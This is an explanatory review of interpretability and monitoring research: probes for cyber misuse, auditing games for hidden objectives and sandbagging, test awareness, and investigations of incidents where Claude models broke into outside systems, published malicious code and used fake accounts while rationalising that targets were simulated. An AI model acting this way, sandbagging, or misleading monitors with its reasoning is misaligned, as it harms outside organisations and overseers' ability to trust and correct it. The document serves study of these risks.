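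A newer probe caught much more cyber misuse than a text monitor did. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built it for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI, and describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters, but it keeps a running memory, so its score at each token also depends on earlier messages. They split long conversations into chunks and labelled each one to test whether the probe could tell a harmful request from the refusal that followed it. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Running the probe on one extra chip slowed Beam's output by 0.6% when 64 people were using it at once.

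That is the strongest result for a probe here, but some of the probe's lead may come from its training on over a million labelled chunks. Comparing it with a text monitor fine-tuned on the same chunks would be a harder test, and would show how much the activations themselves contribute.

Determined attackers are a further problem. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan developed against Beam, and estimate that the probe would have cut their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But attackers cannot respond to the probe in a replay, and Kramár and colleagues say their own methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

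### Ten dangerous conversations in ten million

Even a probe with very good error rates can raise an unmanageable number of false alarms when dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 10 of them dangerous, and a probe catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These rates are close to those of AlphaEvolve's probe on short prompts. On an average day, the probe would raise 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

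Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real. Reviewing each alarm for five minutes would take about 830 hours a day, the work of more than 100 people.

This is also why a ranking score such as 0.999 is weak evidence that a monitor is usable. If 0.1% of harmless conversations scored above every dangerous one, and the rest scored below, the ranking score would be 0.999. Any threshold low enough to catch a single dangerous conversation would produce 10,000 false alarms a day.

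A second stage therefore has to remove almost all the false alarms while keeping nearly all the real ones. A language model could do this at a reasonable cost, since it would read only one conversation in 1,000. If it kept 1% of the false alarms and 90% of the real ones, staff would see about 100 false alarms and 8 real ones, which they could review in about nine hours. For half of the remaining alarms to be real, the model could keep no more than about 8 of the 10,000 false ones.

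Those error rates have to be measured on conversations the probe has already flagged, which are likely to be harder than average. In the DeepMind tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged only 0.3% of ordinary prompts, but 14% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. If all 10,000 false alarms were cybersecurity questions like these, Flash would pass about 1,400 of them on to staff.

The second stage also can't recover dangerous conversations that the probe missed. A developer can reduce these misses by lowering the probe's threshold so that more conversations reach the language model. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, trusting the probe when its score is very high or very low and using a language model for scores in between. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide. They also report a combination that beat Flash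 at about a fiftieth of its cost.

The probe for Beam would need a stricter threshold to work at this scale, and it would then catch fewer attacks than the reported 93.1%. Alfano and colleagues allowed it to flag up to 5% of harmless conversations, which would mean up to 500,000 false alarms a day. They chose those conversations to be difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic would presumably be lower.

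### When models write out less of their reasoning

The monitors above mostly look for people misusing a model. Their requests are in the text, where a second language model can read them, so the main advantage of probes is that they take less compute. Monitoring for bad intentions in the model itself is a different problem, because the model may never write them down.

Reading the chain of thought has worked well on hard tasks because models needed the written steps to solve them. Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's on GPT-6 Astra suggest that this method is becoming less reliable. Training can also make the reasoning less informative, for example if developers penalise suspicious thoughts and the model learns to leave them out. Some experimental models pass vectors from one step of reasoning to the next, leaving no words to read.

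All this increases the demand for internal monitors but doesn't make them more accurate. Apollo Research tested probes for deception on the open model Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. At that rate, 10 million ordinary conversations a day would produce 100,000 false alarms. The researchers called the approach promising but not yet good enough for a robust defence. Smith and colleagues note that linear probes also beat probes built from sparse autoencoders in this work.

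Good training examples for a deception probe are hard to find. Researchers can label a request as harmful by reading it, but a false answer might be a lie, a mistake or part of a role the user asked the model to play. The easiest solution is to instruct a model to lie, but a probe trained on the results may learn to detect the instruction rather than the lie. A model that deceives for its own reasons, without writing anything down, might have rather different activations from one told to lie.

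The most useful comparison would use tasks that a model can complete with or without written reasoning, and would include planted cases of misbehaviour. Researchers could give a text monitor the full transcript, a probe the activations and a third monitor both, then see how many cases each catches as the model writes less reasoning. If the text monitor got worse but the probe did not, developers would have a good reason to rely more on internal methods. If both got worse, the probe may have been detecting the written reasoning.

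### Steering and editing

Prompting is hard to beat for most steering. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared ways to make Google's Gemma 2 models include a chosen concept in their answers. A language model judged whether each answer contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. At detecting concepts, a simple method that subtracts one average activation from another was among the best.

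Sparse autoencoders did better at steering in later work. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguished latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model write about it. Choosing only latents that affect the output improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. Some of the earlier failure may have come from choosing the wrong latents. Steering this way still takes a developer more work than writing a prompt.

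Steering makes more sense than prompting when a prompt would defeat its own purpose. Telling a model that it is not being tested may well make it more likely to treat the situation as a test, which is why a steering vector was useful in the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users also can't use prompts to remove a vector that the developer adds to a model's activations, though strong steering can damage the model's other abilities.

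Removing dangerous knowledge is harder than changing a model's tone. One approach is to find the latents related to bioweapons and hold them at fixed values, but Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which this worked less well than existing methods. RMU, a leading existing method, trains a model to disrupt its own activations on hazardous subjects. But in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous capabilities of RMU-treated models by fine-tuning them on just ten unrelated examples.

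The knowledge had evidently stayed in the weights. A developer might accept this for a model kept on its own servers, because users cannot fine-tune it freely. But if anyone can download the weights, testing the model only with dangerous questions would give false reassurance, so testers would also have to try to restore the knowledge.

### Using internals during training

Steering can also shape what a model learns. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes directions for traits such as flattery and making things up, found by comparing a model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. Subtracting such a vector from a finished model's activations weakens the trait but can make the model less capable. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards worked better. The vector was already pushing the model towards the trait, so training changed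 the weights less in that direction.

Goodfire wants to extend this idea to training as a whole. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* points out that one example teaches a model many things at once. Training on enough maths solutions written in the voice of a pirate, for instance, makes the model better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses the latents of a sparse autoencoder to break the resulting update into labelled parts. A person, or a language model working from written principles, could then keep the improvement in maths and discard the pirate voice.

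Deleting the "pirate" direction from each update doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this and can so far shape relatively simple behaviours. The alternative is better training data, and Goodfire acknowledges that in the pirate case a developer could just rewrite the solutions in plain English. Its method would be more valuable for side effects that nobody anticipated, provided that they show up in the latents.

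The general worry is that training a model on an internal signal can make the signal less reliable. Goodfire says this does happen with naive methods, but that fairly simple changes have prevented it in its experiments. To reduce false statements, Goodfire used a probe's score as a reward but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The training kept working over billions of tokens, and the probe could still detect false statements in the trained model.

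The frozen copy helps because the model in training can change the activations that the probe reads only by writing different text. It could still learn to write text that fools the probe. The probe still worked on the trained model, which is encouraging, but the evidence is for false statements, which are much easier for people to check than a hidden goal would be, because they can be compared with the facts.

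Goodfire also suggests using different interpretability tools for training and for the final test. Faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, would guide training, while slower ones, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate the model, would examine the result. Goodfire admits that this is still hypothetical. Two tools could also fail together if they rely on the same assumption about how models store information.

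Some of this work now studies realistic training. Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its models and training data, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had used its materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains from training. Open data makes such claims much easier for others to check.

OpenAI has since brought in Goodfire to study its own training. The two companies held talks in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed Goodfire among four outside groups that would work inside the company.

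Goodfire's researchers will monitor training runs, look for the causes of problems and help with alignment. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire could best help answer whether internal methods beat simpler ones by publishing a comparison of its results with what OpenAI's researchers would have found and fixed using only the training data and transcripts.

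## Audits and investigations of misbehaving models

Monitors are built to detect something defined in advance, but auditors have to find out what, if anything, is wrong with a model. Investigators of a real incident know what the model did and have to find out why. Examining the model's internals should help with both tasks. The easiest way to test this is to plant a fault in a model and see which auditors find it, because the people who planted it know the right answer.

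### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test of this kind. The researchers who prepared Claude 3.5 Haiku for the test made up 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. A reward model is an AI system that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. The researchers taught Haiku that reward models really make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned to seek high scores in general rather than just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit this.

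Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. After some time to explore, each team was told one of the odd habits and had to explain its cause and list the other habits that came from the same cause. The three teams that could search a sample of the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed.

The successful teams all found the small set of training documents that described the errors. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model for everything it knew about reward models. The teams' tactics included chatting with the model, asking it to rate its own personality, writing the start of a secret note for it to finish and, for some teams, using sparse autoencoders.

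The fastest team, on which one researcher needed only 90 minutes, gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the latents that became active, and found one that responded strongly to the documents about reward models. Anthropic found the crucial documents just as well by searching the training data for documents similar in meaning to the same sentence. This worked because a sentence about an AI behaving badly resembles documents about AI behaving badly. Nobody had needed to look inside the model, although the team's method had at first seemed to extract knowledge that the model was hiding.

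When the investigator starts from the chocolate omelette, however, a search based on the recipe finds only other recipes. The latents active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward-model errors as well as some for cooking, and switching the error latents on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. I think this is the best evidence from the exercise that internal methods can add something, because the investigator starts with only the odd behaviour. However, the people who demonstrated this already knew the answer.

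The game is weak evidence about which method is best. If one of the four teams had been bound to fail for unrelated reasons, there would have been a 1 in 4 chance that it was the team without data. The teams also had different levels of access to the model. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and says its work doesn't establish whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

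### Underperformance and later benchmarks

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder game run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, which could hide a model's dangerous capabilities. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. The auditors tried black-box methods, internal methods and further training, but could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well.

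Training on a single correct demonstration of the task did recover the hidden abilities. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to a tester who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because they can measure its ability after the training without settling whether it was hiding anything.

In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, which allows much broader comparisons than one auditing game with four teams. An AI agent that investigated the models did best with black-box tools, especially those that used another model to write varied prompts. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped. Some tools did well on their own but didn't make the agent more successful, presumably because it still had to decide when to use them and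 how to interpret the output.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in words, have done better in one more recent test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with an NLA could uncover a planted fault in a model without the model's training data, which the fourth team failed to do in 2025. But the result concerns a single misaligned model, and the NLA may have drawn its information about the fault from its own weights. AuditBench covers far more models, so its result is better evidence about audits in general, though it predates the NLA work.

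### Planted faults and natural ones

A planted fault may be unusually easy to find. Anthropic notes that auditors of a real model can't expect a small part of the training data to explain everything wrong with it. A planted fault could also leave a stronger internal signal than a natural one. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes could detect when models with a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) were about to act on it. Researchers had trained those models to behave one way with the trigger and another without it, so a clear difference in the activations is not very surprising. An unintended fault might have no single trigger to produce such a difference.

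An auditing tool's score also depends on how the test models were trained. In AuditBench, models that learned their planted behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made models harder to audit.

A more natural approach is to train a model under conditions that might cause the fault. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of a security incident involving OpenAI's models, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, although nobody had written the attack into its training. None of the eight ordinary Claude models did so. Models like this would be good subjects for a blind auditing game because they would have any side effects of the flawed training as well as the main fault.

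### When a model recognises the test

The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the best-known case of evidence from a model's internals changing the result of a pre-release audit. Steering the model away from the idea of being tested raised its measured rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%, so the original result was not reliable on its own.

The experiment doesn't show that the model would misbehave in 8% of ordinary conversations. Developers choose test situations that might provoke bad behaviour, and a model with an altered activation differs somewhat from the one users receive. The vector might also have damaged the model generally or, as the DeepMind team warned, encouraged misbehaviour directly.

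Researchers can check for general damage by subtracting random vectors of the same length. To check whether subtracting the original vector directly encourages misbehaviour, they could subtract it in situations where the model has no reason to suspect a test. If the subtraction works by removing suspicion, it should make little difference there. If misbehaviour rises just as much, the vector probably represents something other than suspicion.

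Internal methods have since become a regular source of evidence on test awareness. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, internal methods showed the model suspecting a test without writing this in its reasoning.

The 29% is hard to interpret without knowing the tools' false positive rate. If they reported suspicion in 10% of transcripts where the model had none, and never missed a real case, the true figure would be about 21%. A suspicion also doesn't necessarily change what the model does, and testing whether it does requires an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5.

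Anthropic also used interpretability in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which argues, among other things, that the model could not have undermined the tests of its own alignment. The report supports that argument with "exploratory" interpretability work, exercises on deliberately flawed models, and studies of whether the model's written reasoning is faithful. The interpretability work has a limited role, which is to help justify trusting the other tests that supply most of the evidence about how the model behaves.

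### Why did Claude Mythos 5 keep going?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic initially thought the models had attacked real targets believing that these were part of a simulation, which is what the models had mostly written.

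In a much longer assessment that September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, at least in its simple form. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them. It also disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic found all four incidents by searching transcripts, not by examining model internals. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This second search found all four incidents and no others as serious.

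Investigators used internal methods afterwards to help explain what the models had done. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then used a leaked credential to enter a company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. The investigators wanted to know whether its activations matched what it wrote.

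They used NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. They also questioned the model at different points in the transcript and reran it from edited versions. The main results were:

| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Could Mythos 5 recognise evidence of the real internet? | Show each piece of evidence separately to new copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems; the original reasoning did so about 1% of the time |
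| Would clearer evidence stop it? | Edit the transcript just before it committed to the plan, then rerun it | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted about 45% of the time in both cases |
| Did its answers depend on who would see them? | Ask about real-world harm, sometimes as a private note | It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time in private, compared with 13% otherwise |
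| Was it uncertain when it wrote that things were simulated? | T-lens | Words such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control |
| Did its activations suggest a real environment at those times? | NLA | Descriptions for 44 of 234 actions (19%) carried a sign that the environment was real |
| Was it making excuses when it called its actions harmless? | NLA | Descriptions for 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) repeatedly mentioned rationalisation |

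Most of the support for this conclusion comes from the behavioural experiments. They show that the model could recognise the evidence when shown it in isolation, and that acknowledging the risk didn't make it act more carefully. It abandoned its original route to publishing the software only when the researchers inserted an unmistakable statement that the system was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

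The internal evidence is much weaker. The T-lens result has a control, but the difference is small, and a word like "perhaps" could reflect doubt about whether the next step would work. The 19% has no matching figure for a model that really was in a simulation, so it's unclear how often an NLA would mistake a simulation for a real environment. Anthropic also gives an innocent explanation for the 4%. The model was writing an argument that its actions were harmless, so an NLA that mentions "building a justification" may only be describing the text.

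Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, but finds it notable that they agree with the model's answers to questions. I give that agreement only a little weight, because the NLA's output may be a guess based on the text. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

### Two other models, and the monitors

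Anthropic asked a similar question about an unreleased research model that broke into another organisation's system. The NLA's output consistently indicated rationalisation at one point, when the model had established that its internet access was real but was still finding reasons to continue. Otherwise, the internal analysis of its reasoning found no evidence of hidden doubts.

The researchers also asked this model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it indicated it would not, but in 210 of those it continued the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no such sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

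This comparison is useful but may be quite weak. Only 15 of the 225 answers to this question ended with the model stopping. Even if the sign were equally common in those 15, there would be about a 48% chance of seeing none. Also, a model that has decided to stop isn't writing a justification for continuing, so the result would look the same if the NLA were only describing the text. A better comparison would use answers that argue for continuing when the argument is sound.

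Claude Opus 4.7's behavior needed less interpretation because the model wrote openly that it had reached a real company's website, and it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which it engaged with the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. An explicit note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Anthropic could therefore explain this incident fairly well using the transcript, questions and reruns.

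Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, a language model that reads transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, the rate rose to about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. So a monitor can catch less misbehavior when it reads the chain of thought, even a long one.

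Probes did better by one measure. The probe scores from Anthropic's cyber classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three transcripts Anthropic examined. But they also flagged many turns from before the models reached the public internet, when the models were doing their assigned hacking exercises. A probe for cyberattacks can detect an attack without detecting that its target is out of bounds. Anthropic therefore doesn't use these classifiers in hacking evaluations, where they would flag too much.

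### Looking for the cause

Unlike in the 2025 auditing game, Anthropic found no small set of documents or single root cause behind Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Milder forms of it appeared in training but did not become more common as training went on. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated.

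Comparing versions of the model gave the most useful clue. Anthropic had trained one version with tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle, but released a version trained without them, partly because it worried the tasks made the model lazy. In later experiments, a version trained with a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the problem.

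None of this required explaining the mechanism inside the model. Retraining a model with and without a suspected cause is a strong way to test that cause, though it takes a lot of compute and only the developer can do it. Internal methods could be most useful earlier, for identifying which causes are worth testing this way.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned it of anything this severe. The company had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Methods that read a model's internals would have had the same limitation, because an auditor can't read activations from a situation the model was never put in.

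### The AISI incident and the October report

AISI ran into a similar problem in its own cyber tests. It deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

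AISI and Anthropic investigated separately and both published their findings on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives AISI's account. AISI placed the model in simulated copies of the evaluation, studied its actions and reasoning, and asked it what the task allowed. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI found similar results in models from other developers.

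These findings can be obtained without access to activations, and they closely match what Anthropic found in its own incidents. They are therefore a valuable outside check on the behaviour, but less of a check on the reasons for it. The Record notes that Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's chain of thought, so an outside tester may be reading a summary that omits or obscures important steps.

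Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less serious cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around limits on data and web access. Anthropic groups the cases by what the model did, which people can establish from records without knowing what its activations represented. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it withholds some details and the names of the organisations involved to protect those organisations. The affected government agencies can check the account against their own records, but other readers mostly have to trust it.

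People outside Anthropic can check more of the September assessment. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can judge whether the model explained away good evidence. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR has access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. But someone with only the transcript can't reproduce the T-lens or NLA results, which require the model's activations. Even METR would need to run those tools itself with suitable controls to find out how often they are wrong.

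### Better training or better recognition of tests?

Newer models behaved better in Anthropic's simulations. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs of a simulated hacking exercise, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the newer models, or they may be better at recognising evaluations.

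An experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could help to settle this, but it would need more than one vector. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects to be judged, or badly because it concludes that nobody real can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which looks more like the second effect.

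Researchers could try to find separate directions for "someone is judging this" and "nobody real is affected", then weaken each in turn. If weakening the first made harmful actions more common, that would suggest that awareness of being judged had been restraining the newer models. A drop in harmful actions after weakening the second would suggest that the models had been treating the simulation as permission. If researchers instead weakened a single vector that combined both ideas, the two effects might cancel out and leave the overall rate unchanged.

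## Predicting behaviour and extracting scientific knowledge

Auditors can't test a model in every situation it will encounter, but researchers who understood the model well enough could predict its behaviour in untested situations. Developers would also like to predict the effects of a planned round of training, since teaching a model one thing often changes its other traits.

Either kind of forecast is a harder test of understanding than researchers have applied to most explanations. Someone explaining a result they have already seen can search through thousands of circuits for one that fits, but a forecast made beforehand can turn out plainly wrong. Good results on familiar inputs are weak evidence of understanding, because networks that agree on every training example may follow different rules on other inputs. Forecasting the effects of training is harder still, because the relevant mechanism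 doesn't exist yet.

### The network that learned to add

The best-understood case is the small network that learned modular addition by a Fourier method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Its task was to add the two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others for about 10,000 passes through the data, before its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

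The network turns each number into an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations. On a circle of 113 steps, 100 steps followed by 50 more make one full turn plus 37 steps, and 37 is the right answer to 100 + 50. To score each possible answer $c$ to $a + b$, the network adds up several cosine waves with different weights:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

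Every wave reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With $k = 1$ alone, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost as high. The network instead used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five waves had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2. Removing any one of the five waves made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else from its final scores cut its loss by 70%.

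Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the network uses, which explains why it is right about the 70% of pairs it never saw in training. But they did so by studying the finished network, using all the pairs, so they did not forecast anything. The unseen pairs were also the same kind of problem as the training pairs.

They then checked when during training the method had appeared. At each stage, they measured how well the network performed with only the five waves and how much worse it performed without them. The Fourier method developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on unseen pairs stayed flat. That performance jumped afterwards, when a training rule that favours small weights removed the memorised answers.

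Developers would have a valuable warning if they could watch a dangerous ability form like this before it showed up in tests. However, the measurements depend on knowing the five waves, which the researchers got from the finished network, and they say they could not have predicted when the jump would come. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that other training settings can produce different circuits for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how the waves emerge from random starting weights and why the jump is late, but it covers only two-layer networks on one of the simplest tasks in the field.

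### Unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a network is trained to accept properly nested brackets, and every string it is trained to reject has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It could get all of these right by checking the nesting or just by counting. An unfamiliar string such as ")(" would show which it does.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks with this kind of ambiguity. Using only attention patterns on familiar data, they predicted which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar data. This was a real forecast, but the researchers were choosing between rules they already had in mind.

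When researchers disabled the attention patterns, they found that some had been suppressing the rule that their presence predicted. Researchers therefore have to study other networks to learn what such a pattern indicates, but a developer can't train hundreds of copies of a frontier model to do this.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses a language model's internal causal mechanisms to predict whether its answers will be correct. Researchers first identify the mechanism the model uses when it gets familiar prompts right, for example in the name-picking task. They then check whether the model uses the same mechanism on an unfamiliar prompt and, if so, predict a correct answer. They compared this approach with existing methods on five tasks. It could help flag unreliable answers, but it requires running the model on the new prompt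 first, so developers can't use it to predict what the model would do in a situation nobody has tried.

### Misbehaviour that spreads after narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, and the model then suggested robbing a bank to a user who wanted money quickly.

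They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare GPT-4o before and after such training. They picked 1,000 latents whose activity had risen on 44 test prompts, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected misbehaviour most. The latent with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it "toxic persona". The increase in its activity distinguished every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that strengthening a bad one is an easy way to fit bad examples.

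The result closest to a forecast came from mixing good and bad training examples. The toxic persona latent was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still showed 0% misbehaviour on the test. Models began to misbehave on the test when 25% of the health-advice examples were bad, or 75% of the code examples.

This could warn a developer not to add more bad data. But the researchers had to train each model before measuring the latent, and they had found the latent by studying models that were already misaligned. It is also unclear whether the 5% models had a hidden fault or only a harmless trace of one. If it was harmless, a developer who trusted the latent would reject good models. More encouragingly, the latent also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main test, but other tests showed it had become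 more deceptive.

Wang and colleagues made faster progress with the sparse autoencoder than with simpler methods, which is one of the better results for such dictionaries. They admit that the case was fairly easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had given the models only brief further training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed one of these advantages by finding persona directions before any misaligned version of the model existed, and also compared them with random directions.

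Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the main effect in four open models. Steering one model with a single latent produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful latents and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A developer who screened training text using only these latents would therefore get false alarms.

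### Forecasts made before training

Developers can use persona vectors to steer a model and also to predict, before any training, which traits the training data would teach it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. A researcher runs the original model on a training example and measures how far its activations move along the direction for a trait such as flattery, compared with the model's usual activations. Examples that move them a long way are likely to teach the trait, even if a language model checking the examples would not flag them.

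There is good reason to expect this to work, because fine-tuning can have much the same effect as adding a constant vector to the residual stream (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026). If that vector lies along the flattery direction, the training amounts to permanently steering the model towards flattery. However, the forecast covers only traits for which somebody has made a vector.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) attempts to predict how often a model will show a behaviour after training. The method averages the activations that the training data produces in the original model, then adds this average while the model answers test questions. In one test on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, it predicted a rate of 23.2% for a hidden behaviour, and the rate after training was 63.4%. Methods that used only the wording or meaning of the data predicted 0%. The internal method correctly predicted the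 direction of the change but badly underestimated its size. On two other models, it took between about 10% and 27% of the computing time that training needed.

Researchers can also forecast a model's behaviour well by reading its training data, without access to its internals. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had an AI agent read a dataset, then used a language model to rate how strongly and broadly the data would push a model to misbehave. They used a simple statistical model to combine these ratings with how common each fault was in other training runs and how often the target model already showed it. They tested the forecasts on held-out datasets and on five models stronger than any used to build the system.

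The system ranked a case in which a fault emerged above one in which it didn't about 80% of the time. The best language model that the researchers asked for a direct forecast did so 65% of the time. However, the researchers measured faults with multiple-choice questions, and using the forecasts to filter training data brought no clear benefit in simulated conversations. They did not test internal methods on the same questions, partly because outsiders can't read the activations of the proprietary models. It is therefore unclear from this work whether looking inside a model would predict faults better than reading its training data.

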